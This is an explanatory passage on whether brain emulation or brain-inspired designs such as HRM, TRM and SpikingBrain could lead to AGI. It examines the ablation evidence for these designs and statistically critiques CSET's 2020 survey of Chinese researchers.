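*ApproxBrain* (2026) states that a connectome "describes possibility, not sufficiency". How a nervous system uses its wiring depends on several things that an electron microscope mostly cannot detect.

Counting synapses gives only a rough estimate of how strongly one neuron affects another, because synapses differ in strength and the effect also depends on the receptors at each one. Neurons of different types have different ion channels, so the same input can make one fire steadily and another fire in a short burst. Some neurons also pass current directly to their neighbors through gap junctions, which the images often do not show.

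Chemical signals can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its wiring. For example, a hungry fly and a well-fed fly can have nearly the same connectome but respond differently to a drop of sugar. In the worm, researchers have found 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs, with effects that last from seconds to hours.

Learning changes the strengths of synapses and, over time, the wiring. A connectome records a nervous system's wiring at a single moment, so it doesn't show how learning would change the system afterward. Even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much of this difference matters.

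Researchers could try to find the missing values by adjusting a model until it matches recordings, but many different combinations of values can produce the same activity. A model with the wrong combination would match the recordings and then fail in a new situation. The best way to find the right combination is to stimulate neurons one at a time and measure what changes elsewhere, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm. A connectome makes this much easier. Only about one in 10,000 pairs of neurons in the fly's brain shares a synapse, so researchers could skip measuring the other pairs if those have little direct effect on each other.

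Another approach is to estimate a model's unknown values by training it on a task. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in films. The simulated neurons showed several known properties of real ones, including which direction of movement each type responds to most strongly. This approach works only if researchers already know what the circuit does, which they rarely do for circuits far from the senses and muscles.

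### The larval zebrafish

The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at work, but its wiring map, unlike the fly's, was still unfinished in 2025. In the largest recording, a microscope followed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The microscope took about one image a second, roughly 100 times too slow to track the fastest neurons.

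A machine learning model trained on this recording can predict the next few seconds of activity, but it becomes less accurate further into the future. It does not include the fish's wiring, body or senses. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its predictions for this one.

simZFish, from 2024, has a body with seven segments and two cameras for eyes. Its simple network, based on recordings from the relevant brain area, reproduces the reflex that keeps a larva in place when the scene around it seems to move. A robot running the network held its position in flowing water using vision alone. It does nothing else that a larva does, such as hunting or learning to avoid danger.

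In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring map of the fish whose brain activity had been recorded within about a year. Researchers would then have nearly complete records of activity and wiring for the same vertebrate, which would be the best opportunity so far to learn how one determines the other.

### The mouse

Neither kind of data is close to complete for the mouse. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By early 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibers of only about 1,700 of those neurons. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers think a map of the whole brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

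Recording neurons' activity is a harder problem, because tissue scatters light and microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters of the brain. The largest recording so far captured about a million neurons, all near the surface, at two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to emulate a mouse will have to infer what its neurons do from their structure and molecules, something no one can do yet, even for a worm.

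The best mouse models cover small pieces of the brain. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of part of the visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by a ring of 179,000 simpler ones. It reproduced how strongly different cell types respond to moving stripes and which directions they prefer, and independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. In a later study, the model's electrical currents did not match recordings until researchers adjusted its connections and added feedback from other brain areas.

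### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

The two most famous attempts to simulate a mammal's brain started long before these data existed. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, and said in a 2009 talk that a digital human brain could be ready within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. A year later, hundreds of neuroscientists warned in an open letter that the project was too narrow and likely to fail. The project then shifted toward shared databases and computing tools, and ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million.

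Neither project simulated a whole rodent or human brain. Blue Brain's largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimeters of rat cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain, and 14.2 billion synapses.

The team had no connectome, so it generated one. A program placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, gave them branches copied from real cells, connected branches that came close to each other, and removed connections until the number of synapses was about right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this gives only "realistic instantiations of possible connectomes". A real circuit may follow wiring rules unrelated to which branches are close, and a generated one would miss them. The team also tested its model partly against data from areas of the cortex other than the one it was meant to represent.

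Schons writes that the projects advanced useful tools and data, although several goals proved harder to reach than expected. The rat model's spontaneous activity resembles that of living cortex, and the model reproduces some experiments in which researchers switched off selected neurons. Its software is public, and later mouse models drew on its methods. A detailed simulation built from averages is useful for studying cortex, which is a good defense of the research. It doesn't defend the original promise, because nobody showed that the simulation could do anything a rat does.

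### Simulations the size of a human brain

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. In the Digital Twin Brain, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes another simulation of 86 billion neurons, which ran on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer and reproduced resting activity in healthy brains and in epilepsy.

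Neither is an emulation of a human brain, because neither contains a human brain's wiring. Lu and colleagues took their connections from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The scans show roughly how strongly two cubes connect, and the program then assigns the individual connections by probability. This method can reproduce the number of neurons and the amount of connection between regions, but not which particular neurons connect. Anything that a person has learned would be lost, along with any circuit that depends on those specific connections.

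After the team fitted CerebroSim to brain scans, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with the real scans across the cortex. But a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a vast range of different circuits could match it equally well. Although CerebroSim is the size of a human brain, it could not learn even one word, because its synapses never change. Its developers found too little biological evidence to set the rules of learning for a whole brain.

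Other "digital brains" are much coarser. 张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team built models of 6,986 people's brains, each made of 90 connected regions instead of neurons. The models help researchers compare healthy aging with dementia. Stanford scientists plan to collect data over five years to train a digital twin of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model of this kind could be medically valuable without being able to reason.

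### What this means for the route to AGI

The fly model modestly supports the idea that a copy of a brain could work in principle. It predicted which cells drive feeding even though it treated its 127,400 neurons as identical and ignored most of their chemistry. Much biological detail doesn't seem to matter, at least for simple circuits.

This result doesn't justify conclusions about general intelligence. Learning and memory in brains depend on changing synapses and on chemical signals, which the largest models leave out or reduce to almost nothing. Simulations of reflexes can't show whether a simplified copy could also learn.

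Emulation is far behind language models as a route to AGI. Language models were solving open problems in physics within nine years of the first transformer, while researchers still cannot reproduce the ordinary behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, forty years after the first worm connectome. The main obstacle is still data, not computing power. Imaging a human brain at synaptic resolution within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording all its neurons will probably never be possible.

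Some of the delay is due to a lack of effort. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, and only a fraction of that went toward emulation. More money would probably produce a convincing emulation of a worm or fly much sooner, but it would help less with the human brain, where physics limits what anyone can record.

Advances in AI could also speed up emulation. Automatic tracing software helped cut the cost of mapping each neuron from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* used Claude models, including Fable 5.2, to write part of its simulation code. If anyone emulates a human brain, very capable AI will probably have done much of the work, in which case emulation would result from advanced AI rather than lead to it.

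## Experiments comparing brain-inspired designs with ordinary networks

Researchers can test individual features borrowed from the brain, though nobody can yet test whether a copied brain would be generally intelligent. To test a feature, they build two networks that differ only in that feature and compare their performance. Few published comparisons isolate a feature this well. In the best-studied case, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, later experiments showed that most of the gain came from parts of the method other than its brain-like hierarchy.

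### What a fair comparison needs

If a network with a brain-inspired memory beats an ordinary network by ten points, the memory may be the reason, but the first network may also have had more training data, computing power or parameters, or its developers may have spent longer tuning it. A fair test keeps all of these equal. It also needs an ablation that replaces only the brain-inspired part with an ordinary part of the same size. Deleting the part is a weaker test, because a smaller network often does worse regardless of which part was removed.

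Researchers cannot always match data, size and computing power all at once. Many brain-inspired networks are recurrent, meaning they run the same weights several times before producing an output. A network that runs its weights four times does about four times as much arithmetic as an ordinary network of the same size. To match the arithmetic, researchers have to enlarge the ordinary network or train it for longer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing weights mainly reduces the number of parameters, not the amount of computation, so a "tiny" recurrent model can still take a lot of computing power to run.

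The result of an ablation also depends on the rest of the system. A part that adds nothing to one network may help a larger one, or one trained on different data. A general claim about a design therefore needs support from several ablations in different settings.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe HRM, a small network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They base it on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. Different levels work at different speeds, seen in slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Feedback connections let the brain refine its first response.

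HRM accordingly has a slow module for planning and a fast module for detailed work. Let *x* be the input, *l*ᵢ the state of the fast module after step *i*, and *h*ᵢ the state of the slow one. The fast module updates at every step:

*l*ᵢ = *F*(*l*ᵢ₋₁, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

The slow module updates only at every *T*th step, and otherwise keeps its state:

*h*ᵢ = *G*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *l*ᵢ) if *i* is a multiple of *T*, and *h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₋₁ if not

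*F* and *G* are small transformers with four layers each. In the main experiments, *T* was 2 and each pass had two cycles, so a pass consisted of four fast updates and two slow ones.

An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times. The model produces an answer after each pass and starts the next one from the state it has reached. During training, it receives a correction after every pass, and a learned signal can end the loop early. The loop makes the network very deep for its size, with 4 layers × 3 updates × 2 cycles × 16 passes = 384 layers of computation.

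HRM, which has 27 million parameters, is best known for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three examples of a colored grid changing into another, then applies it to a new grid. After training on about 1,000 examples, HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the public test set, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both much larger models. In a Sapient press release on ACN Newswire, chief executive Guan Wang said of HRM, "We believe it will reach, then surpass, human intelligence".

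The paper also compares HRM with the mouse cortex using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. If activity varies equally in ten directions and no others, the ratio is 10. In mice, the ratio is about 2.25 times as large in higher areas of the cortex as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, the slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast one 30, so the slow module's was about three times as large. The two modules of an untrained copy had almost equal ratios, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that the model needs this difference to succeed.

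HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as the paper's control, an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The two-speed design may not explain the whole gap, because HRM also had a mechanism for deciding how many times to refine an answer, which the control lacked.

### What the ablations found

ARC Prize first checked HRM's score by testing it on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which it calls impressive for such a small model. A model that had only been fitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

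The team then changed one part of the method at a time. When it replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two networks did equally well. With more passes, HRM did better, but it used more computing power than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead.

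The outer loop made a much larger difference. One round of refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes instead of one doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer the test puzzles.

HRM's training set included the worked examples, though not the answers, of the 400 puzzles it was later tested on. ARC Prize also trained the model on those examples alone, without the other 560 training tasks, and the score fell from 41% to 31%. So the model learned mostly from the test puzzles' own examples, and only a little from practice on other puzzles. It also trained on up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colors, but about 300 versions were enough for nearly the full score.

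HRM's most serious limitation for general intelligence is how it identifies a puzzle. At test time it receives the new grid and an identification code, but not the examples that show the rule. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that code, so unlike a person, it cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without being trained again.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) ran a different ablation at MIT. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight to keep the total the same. The simpler model did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This also weakens the comparison with mice, because a model with only one module cannot have a mouse-like difference between two modules, so that difference does not explain HRM's performance in this test.

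These experiments count against the hierarchy, but not against every idea that HRM's developers took from the brain. The developers list feedback among the features they borrowed, and say brain rhythms that control when learning occurs inspired the repeated corrections. By that account, the outer loop, which clearly helps, is also brain-inspired. But the case for crediting neuroscience is weak, because engineers could have built the loop from either of two existing machine-learning methods. ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier network that also refines its answers repeatedly. Ge and colleagues show that HRM's training closely matches that of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

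The loop also works less like deliberate reasoning than the description of a planner and a worker suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to stop at the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state is a correct solution.

### A smaller model without the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept HRM's repeated refinement but dropped the biological explanation. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network with two layers. It stores its current answer and its working notes between steps, and alternates between updating the notes and the answer. In her interpretation, HRM's two modules also store an answer and notes, and explaining them doesn't require a comparison with the cortex.

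TRM has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the TRM paper won first place in the 2025 paper award. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested how individual parts of the design affected performance on very hard sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing. The full model solved 87.4%. Using two separate networks instead of one reduced this to 82.4%, despite doubling the number of parameters.

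Accuracy fell even more, from 87.4% to 56.5%, when Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's training shortcut back into TRM. Training a recurrent network normally means tracing an error back through all the steps that led to it. HRM traces it back through only the last two. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it more plausible for a brain. The shortcut is mathematically sound if the network has settled into a stable state, but Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM usually hasn't.

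TRM shows that a designer can improve on HRM without drawing on neuroscience. It doesn't prove that brain-inspired features are useless, because its success comes from recurrence, which brains also have. Like HRM, TRM is specialized for puzzles and gives no evidence of general ability.

### The developers' next experiment

Sapient's next paper made several of the comparisons that its first had lacked, though the company did not answer ARC Prize point by point. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the two-speed design into a language model with a billion parameters and also changed the training. Language models normally learn to predict every word of a text. HRM-Text learned only from questions or instructions paired with responses, and only had to predict the response. It could also read the whole question at once, while an ordinary model processes each word using only the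 words before it.

The experiment tests these changes separately and gives an ordinary transformer the same benefits and total computing power. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Training method | MMLU, transformer | MMLU, HRM | GSM8K, transformer | GSM8K, HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the whole text | 40.6 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
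| Predict only the response | 47.7 | 50.6 | 69.8 | 79.9 |
| Predict only the response, reading the whole question at once | 53.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 84.5 |

The two changes in training raised the transformer's MMLU score by 12.6 points, and replacing the transformer with HRM then added 7.6. On GSM8K, the gains were 26.7 and 9.5 points. The training method, which is not based on the cortex, contributed more than the architecture, but the architecture helped on every benchmark in the table.

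Part of that help could come from recurrence alone. The best control for this is a looped transformer with the same size and amount of recurrence as HRM but no separate fast and slow modules. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, it scored 76.2% and HRM scored 82.2%. Another recurrent design without the two-speed hierarchy scored 79.9%. This is the best evidence so far that the hierarchy itself helps, and it conflicts with the results on puzzles. The comparison comes from HRM's developers, who had more reason to tune HRM than the other designs, and HRM's scores all come from a single trained model. Some DROP questions also appeared in the training data, although HRM scored 81.1% on the questions that did not.

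Wang and colleagues also tested TRM's idea of using one shared network. At 600 million parameters, HRM did about as well as TRM on most tests with half the computing power. At a billion parameters, TRM's training became unstable and its GSM8K score was 17 points lower than HRM's. But to keep the computing power equal, the team had TRM repeat its steps fewer times, which they suspect caused the instability. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having two modules.

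### Spiking language models

HRM takes its overall organization from the brain. Other researchers have built spiking language models, which should use less energy on suitable neuromorphic hardware. Experiments on these models are unusually informative because they separate the effect of spikes from most other changes.

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two brain-inspired models they built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xu Bo, one of the project's two leaders, is among the senior Chinese scientists who doubt that today's language models will lead to general AI. The team modified an ordinary transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways instead of training a brain-inspired network from scratch.

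First, it replaced the standard attention mechanism, in which doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Some layers of SpikingBrain-7B use only nearby words, and the others keep a running summary of fixed size, which Pan and colleagues compare to human memory. With an input of a million tokens (words or parts of words), the model began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. The change also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 74.2% to 65.8%. A larger version with 76 billion parameters, which kept some standard attention, came much closer to Qwen, scoring 73.6% against 75.3%.

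Second, the team converted each number passing through the network into a whole number of spikes, using a threshold that adapts so that units are neither silent nor constantly active. This neuron is much simplified. Neurons in realistic spiking models lose charge between spikes, but Pan and colleagues removed that feature because it made large networks hard to train. On ordinary graphics chips, the model stores the spike counts instead of sending timed pulses, though a neuromorphic chip could later turn the counts into pulses.

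Comparing the same model with and without spikes isolates their effect fairly well. With spikes, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger one. Some of that loss may come from storing the weights less precisely, which the team did at the same time. The spikes did not make the models more capable, but the team had added them to save energy and had not claimed they would improve capability.

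The first estimate of the saving was very large. The calculation uses published energy costs in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule:

- an ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition: 1.5 picojoules
- an 8-bit multiplication and addition: 0.23 picojoules
- the spiking version: 1.13 spikes on average × 0.03 picojoules per addition = 0.034 picojoules

That is 97.7% less than the 16-bit version and 85.2% less than the 8-bit one. The estimate assumes idealized hardware and counts only arithmetic, but a real chip also uses energy to move data and control the circuit.

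Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, made a better comparison for their next model. They designed two circuits for the same manufacturing process, one for spikes and one for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, and simulated both with data from the real network. At the higher of two clock speeds, the spiking circuit used 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the ordinary circuit's 593. It also took up 70.6% less area. The power saving is still valuable, but it is far below the 85% that the simpler calculation had suggested. These results come from simulating one kind of circuit, and a complete chip could use a quite different amount of energy to answer a question.

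SpikingBrain2.0, with 5 billion parameters, started from the transformer Qwen3-4B and again stayed slightly behind it. Before further training to follow instructions, it averaged 66.3% on eight tests, against 69.6% for a Qwen3-4B model. The gap was much wider on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, where its reasoning version first scored 33% and Qwen's scored 77%. After the team trained the model to imitate Qwen's answers, it reached 47%. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to a lack of equally difficult training problems, so it isn't clear that the architecture caused it.

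### Efficiency and generality

The SpikingBrain experiments support the old claim that spikes can save energy, but not the claim that spikes make AI more general. The models got their knowledge and reasoning from an ordinary transformer and lost a little of both. A cheaper model could still help AI progress indirectly, because the same budget would pay for more computation.

Claims about data efficiency need similar care. Pan and colleagues write that the first SpikingBrain needed less than 2% of the data used to train comparable models. It trained on 150 billion tokens, but the Qwen model it started from had already trained on 18 trillion. This shows that converting a trained transformer takes little additional data, but it is weak evidence that a brain-like network learns from less data. HRM started with random weights and learned to solve hard puzzles from 1,000 examples, which is impressive.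 But TRM did better with the same kind of data and no brain-inspired hierarchy.

HRM-Text comes closest to showing a gain in both efficiency and breadth. It cost about $1,500 to train and did about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had used 96 to 432 times as much computing power. But most of those models were trained on raw text, while HRM-Text was trained on tasks formatted much like the test questions. The table above shows how much that can help.

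None of these systems addresses the inability to keep learning after training, which is where the brain's example seems most relevant. A fair test of a brain-inspired remedy would train two networks, one with the remedy and one without, on the same series of tasks, then measure how well each still performed the first. The control should use experience replay, since that simple method might work just as well.

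### Unequal funding

No system deliberately modeled on how the brain works has matched the leading general models. The language models that HRM beat in 2025 are long out of date. HRM-Text and SpikingBrain compete with small open models, not with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

This is weaker evidence against brain-inspired designs than it seems, because their developers have had far less to spend. The most expensive rival in Sapient's comparison, a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters, would have cost about $640,000 to train at the price per operation that Sapient paid. The leading models cost far more. A small budget also limits which experiments are possible. Developers can afford to convert an existing transformer, but a converted model is little evidence of what a brain-inspired network would learn by itself.

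The available hardware also suits ordinary networks better. Pan and colleagues simplified their neurons partly because realistic ones run badly on the graphics chips used to train large models. A more faithful spiking network might work better on other chips, but few developers could afford to test this.

Unequal funding explains why there has been no large test, but it isn't evidence that brain-inspired designs would outperform ordinary networks in one. An advantage in a small network can disappear in a larger one. Training both kinds of network with equal computing power at a series of increasing sizes would show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks. Sapient's experiments stop at a billion parameters for HRM and three billion for transformers.

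## The 2020 survey that asked whether brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI

No one has yet compared brain-inspired and ordinary networks at the scale of the leading models, so predictions about which will reach AGI still rest partly on judgment. In early 2020, CSET asked researchers in China for their predictions. Hannas and colleagues were studying the Chinese government's program to combine AI with brain science, and wanted to know where it was heading and whether it should concern other countries. They relied mainly on official plans, institute websites and journal articles, and added the survey as a supplement, which they describe as exploratory.

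### How CSET ran the survey

The survey was online from January 5 to March 4, 2020. It had 42 questions, which CSET wrote in English and translated into Chinese. CSET invited 390 "specialists", who worked on brain-inspired AI, and 452 "generalists", who worked on AI or neuroscience but not specifically on brain-inspired AI. Of these 842 people, 24 specialists and 25 generalists completed the survey, a response rate of 5.8%.

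Three-quarters of the specialists had a background in neuroscience, compared with 12% of the generalists. The generalists mostly came from computer or information science. The specialists worked mainly at Beijing Normal University, Fudan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Many of the generalists worked at Tsinghua University or at technical universities in Xi'an, Hefei and Dalian.

Almost all the respondents said they regularly worked with foreign scholars, and 86% had studied or worked in another country. Researchers with ties abroad may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire from an American university, so the 49 could be more international than the 842. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can now check who replied.

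CSET sent its survey reminders during the Spring Festival holiday, and the COVID-19 outbreak overlapped with the whole survey. Wuhan, which has several laboratories in this field, went into lockdown on January 23. The timing probably greatly reduced the number of responses, but there is no obvious reason why it would have changed the proportion of "yes" answers. Hannas and colleagues say the response rate is to be expected for an online international survey. That may be true, but a survey with a normal response rate can still give a misleading result.

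### What the researchers answered

The English version of the question was "Will brain-inspired AI research lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI)", with AGI defined as "human-equivalent intelligence or better". Respondents could also choose "don't know". The question had no deadline and did not include the word "someday", which CSET used in its account of the result.

Hannas and colleagues published percentages, but the groups are small enough to work out how many people each percentage represents. For example, 83% of the 24 specialists must be 20 people, because 19 would be 79% and 21 would be 88%. The table shows the main results with these reconstructed numbers. A dash means CSET gave no separate figure for the group.

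| Answer | Specialists (of 24) | Generalists (of 25) | Everyone (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI | 20 (83%) | 16 (64%) | 36 (74%) |
| Brain-inspired AI is "transformational" | 10 (42%) | 7 (28%) | 17 (35%) |
| It is a normal progression of AI research | – | – | 19 (39%) |
| It is one of many parallel approaches | – | – | 13 (27%) |
| It will have more impact than competing approaches over the next five years | – | – | 41 (84%) |
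| Neuromorphic computing will have an impact | 19 (79%) | 10 (40%) | 29 (59%) |
| There is no concern in China about AI safety | 8 (33%) | 3 (12%) | 11 (22%) |
| The safety of next-generation AI requires international agreements | – | – | 47 (96%) |

The 74% total reported for the AGI question should be 73%, since 36 out of 49 is 73.47%, but the difference is too small to matter. CSET may have averaged the two groups' percentages, which gives 73.67%.

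More importantly, CSET did not say how many people answered "no". Thirteen people did not answer "yes", but any number of them could have chosen "don't know", so we can't conclude that 36% of the generalists rejected the idea.

Among those who predicted AGI, 63% thought it was more than ten years away. The generalists were evenly split between five to ten years and more than ten, while the specialists leaned toward more than ten. When asked about obstacles to China's next-generation AI program, 92% of respondents named inadequate basic research and only 16% named inadequate funding.

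Only one prediction in the table, about impact over five years, has passed its deadline. OpenAI released GPT-3 about three months after the survey closed, and by early 2025 large language models had made far more impact than anything modeled closely on the brain. The 84% were right only if "brain-inspired" includes ordinary neural networks. They may also have predicted less than CSET's wording suggests. Respondents could apparently select several approaches, since so many also chose neuromorphic computing. If so, the 84% expected brain-inspired AI to have an impact but did not necessarily rank it first.

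### The margin of error

Even if the 49 respondents were a random sample of researchers, the 74% would be imprecise. Wilson's formula gives a range that would contain the true percentage in about 95 out of 100 such samples. With *p* as the share who said yes, *n* as the number of respondents and *z* = 1.96, the range is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

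For 36 out of 49, this gives 60% to 84%. A random sample with this result would be good evidence that most researchers agreed, but poor evidence of how large the majority was. The ranges for the two groups are wider, at 64% to 93% for specialists and 45% to 80% for generalists, so fewer than half of all generalists might have said yes.

The gap of 19 percentage points between the groups could easily be chance. If the 49 answers, 36 of them "yes", were randomly divided between the 24 specialists and 25 generalists, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in five. CSET would have needed nearly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

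The gap over neuromorphic computing is harder to explain by chance, since one so large would arise randomly less than 1% of the time. But with 42 questions to compare, a few large gaps are likely to appear by luck.

The overall figure of 74% also depends on how many people CSET surveyed from each group. Specialists made up half of the respondents, but they are presumably a much smaller share of all AI researchers in China. If they were 5%, and both groups answered as they did in the survey, 65% of researchers would say yes. The 74% is therefore not an estimate for Chinese AI researchers in general, and differences between those who replied and those who didn't could skew it further.

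### The 94% who did not answer

The margin of error covers only the luck of random sampling. It does not cover non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Here 793 of the 842 invited researchers gave no complete answer. If *Y* of them would have said yes, the true share among everyone invited was

(36 + *Y*)/842

Without an assumption about the 793 researchers who did not reply, the share of invited researchers who agree could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the 793 would have said yes, to 98%, if all of them would have. For a majority of the invited researchers to agree, at least 386 of the 793, or 49%, would have had to say yes.

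Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate difference in willingness to reply could change the result. Suppose that people who would say yes were twice as likely to complete the survey as everyone else. Each of the 13 other respondents would then represent twice as many people as each one who said yes, and the true share of yes answers would be 36/(36 + 26), or 58%. If they were three times as likely, the share would be 36/(36 + 39), or 48%, which is less than a majority. That would require response rates of only about 9% among people who would say yes and 3% among the rest, which the published results do not rule out.

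The survey could plausibly overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about brain-inspired AI, because someone who thinks it is a dead end has little reason to answer 42 questions about it. It could also underrepresent them, since some of the field's most committed researchers run large institutes and may have been too busy to reply.

### Why CSET called the specialists pessimistic

Hannas and colleagues conclude that although many Chinese scientists believe brain-inspired AI may someday lead to AGI, specialists are "more pessimistic about its prospects". This seems to contradict their results, in which more specialists than generalists said yes.

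A footnote resolves most of the contradiction by showing that the pessimism is about timing. More of the specialists thought AGI was over ten years away, which Hannas and colleagues attribute to the "sobering effects of hands-on research". A specialist can consistently believe that brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI, but not soon.

The evidence that specialists and generalists differ on timing is no stronger than the evidence that they differ on the yes-or-no question. The published 63% fits 22 out of 35 people, which would mean that one of the 36 who said yes did not answer the timing question. In that case, 14 of 19 specialists and 8 of 16 generalists chose the later date. Randomly reassigning the answers between the two groups would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

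The timing question may have covered AGI from any source, not just brain-inspired AI. In a later account of the survey in *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain that the generalists were predicting AGI "through any means". If the specialists answered the same question, their later dates show caution about AGI in general and do not show that they doubted their own approach. The 63% could then also include people who expected AGI but did not think brain-inspired research would produce it, which would make the reconstructed numbers less certain.

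The report's description of attitudes to safety has a similar problem. Hannas and colleagues refer to the specialists' "lesser concern with AI safety". But the survey asked about the general level of concern in China, not the respondents' own, so a specialist who was very worried but thought nobody else was would have answered "no concern".

### What "lead to" leaves open

A respondent who said yes could have had in mind any of the four readings of "leads to AGI" described earlier (possible in principle, a contribution, sufficient, or first), and respondents were not asked which. Only 17 people called brain-inspired AI transformational, and the other 32 saw it as a normal progression or one of many parallel approaches. Even if all 17 were among the 36 who said yes, the other 19 did not consider the field transformational. So more than half of those who said yes probably did not mean that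 brain-inspired AI would replace existing methods. Many may have meant only that it would contribute to AGI.

The wording of such questions can make a large difference. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), an earlier international survey by Müller and Bostrom, listed research approaches and asked which "might contribute the most" to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several. Algorithms from computational neuroscience got 42%, compared with 48% for cognitive science, 40% for artificial neural networks and 29% for whole brain emulation. Respondents had to compare how much the approaches might contribute, whereas a CSET respondent could say that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI while believing the same of three other approaches.

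Translation adds some uncertainty. The usual Chinese name for the field, 类脑智能, can mean "brain-like" as well as "brain-inspired" intelligence. Respondents could more easily agree that brain-like intelligence will lead to human-level intelligence than that borrowing ideas from neuroscience will. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also broader than the English one. According to Hannas and colleagues in 2022, Chinese documents use it for more broadly capable AI, which may be below, at or above the human level. The survey's definition of AGI should have prevented misunderstanding of this term, if the translation kept the definition and respondents paid attention to it.

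Specialists also had a personal stake in the answer because their careers depended on brain-inspired AI. 92% of them had funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which had created a category for AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience two years earlier. Saying yes also came close to endorsing the field's official purpose. In a 2016 review that Hannas and colleagues summarize, Zeng Yi and two other leading Chinese scientists wrote that the goal was to "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) observes that scientists in the field tend to equate their research with AGI.

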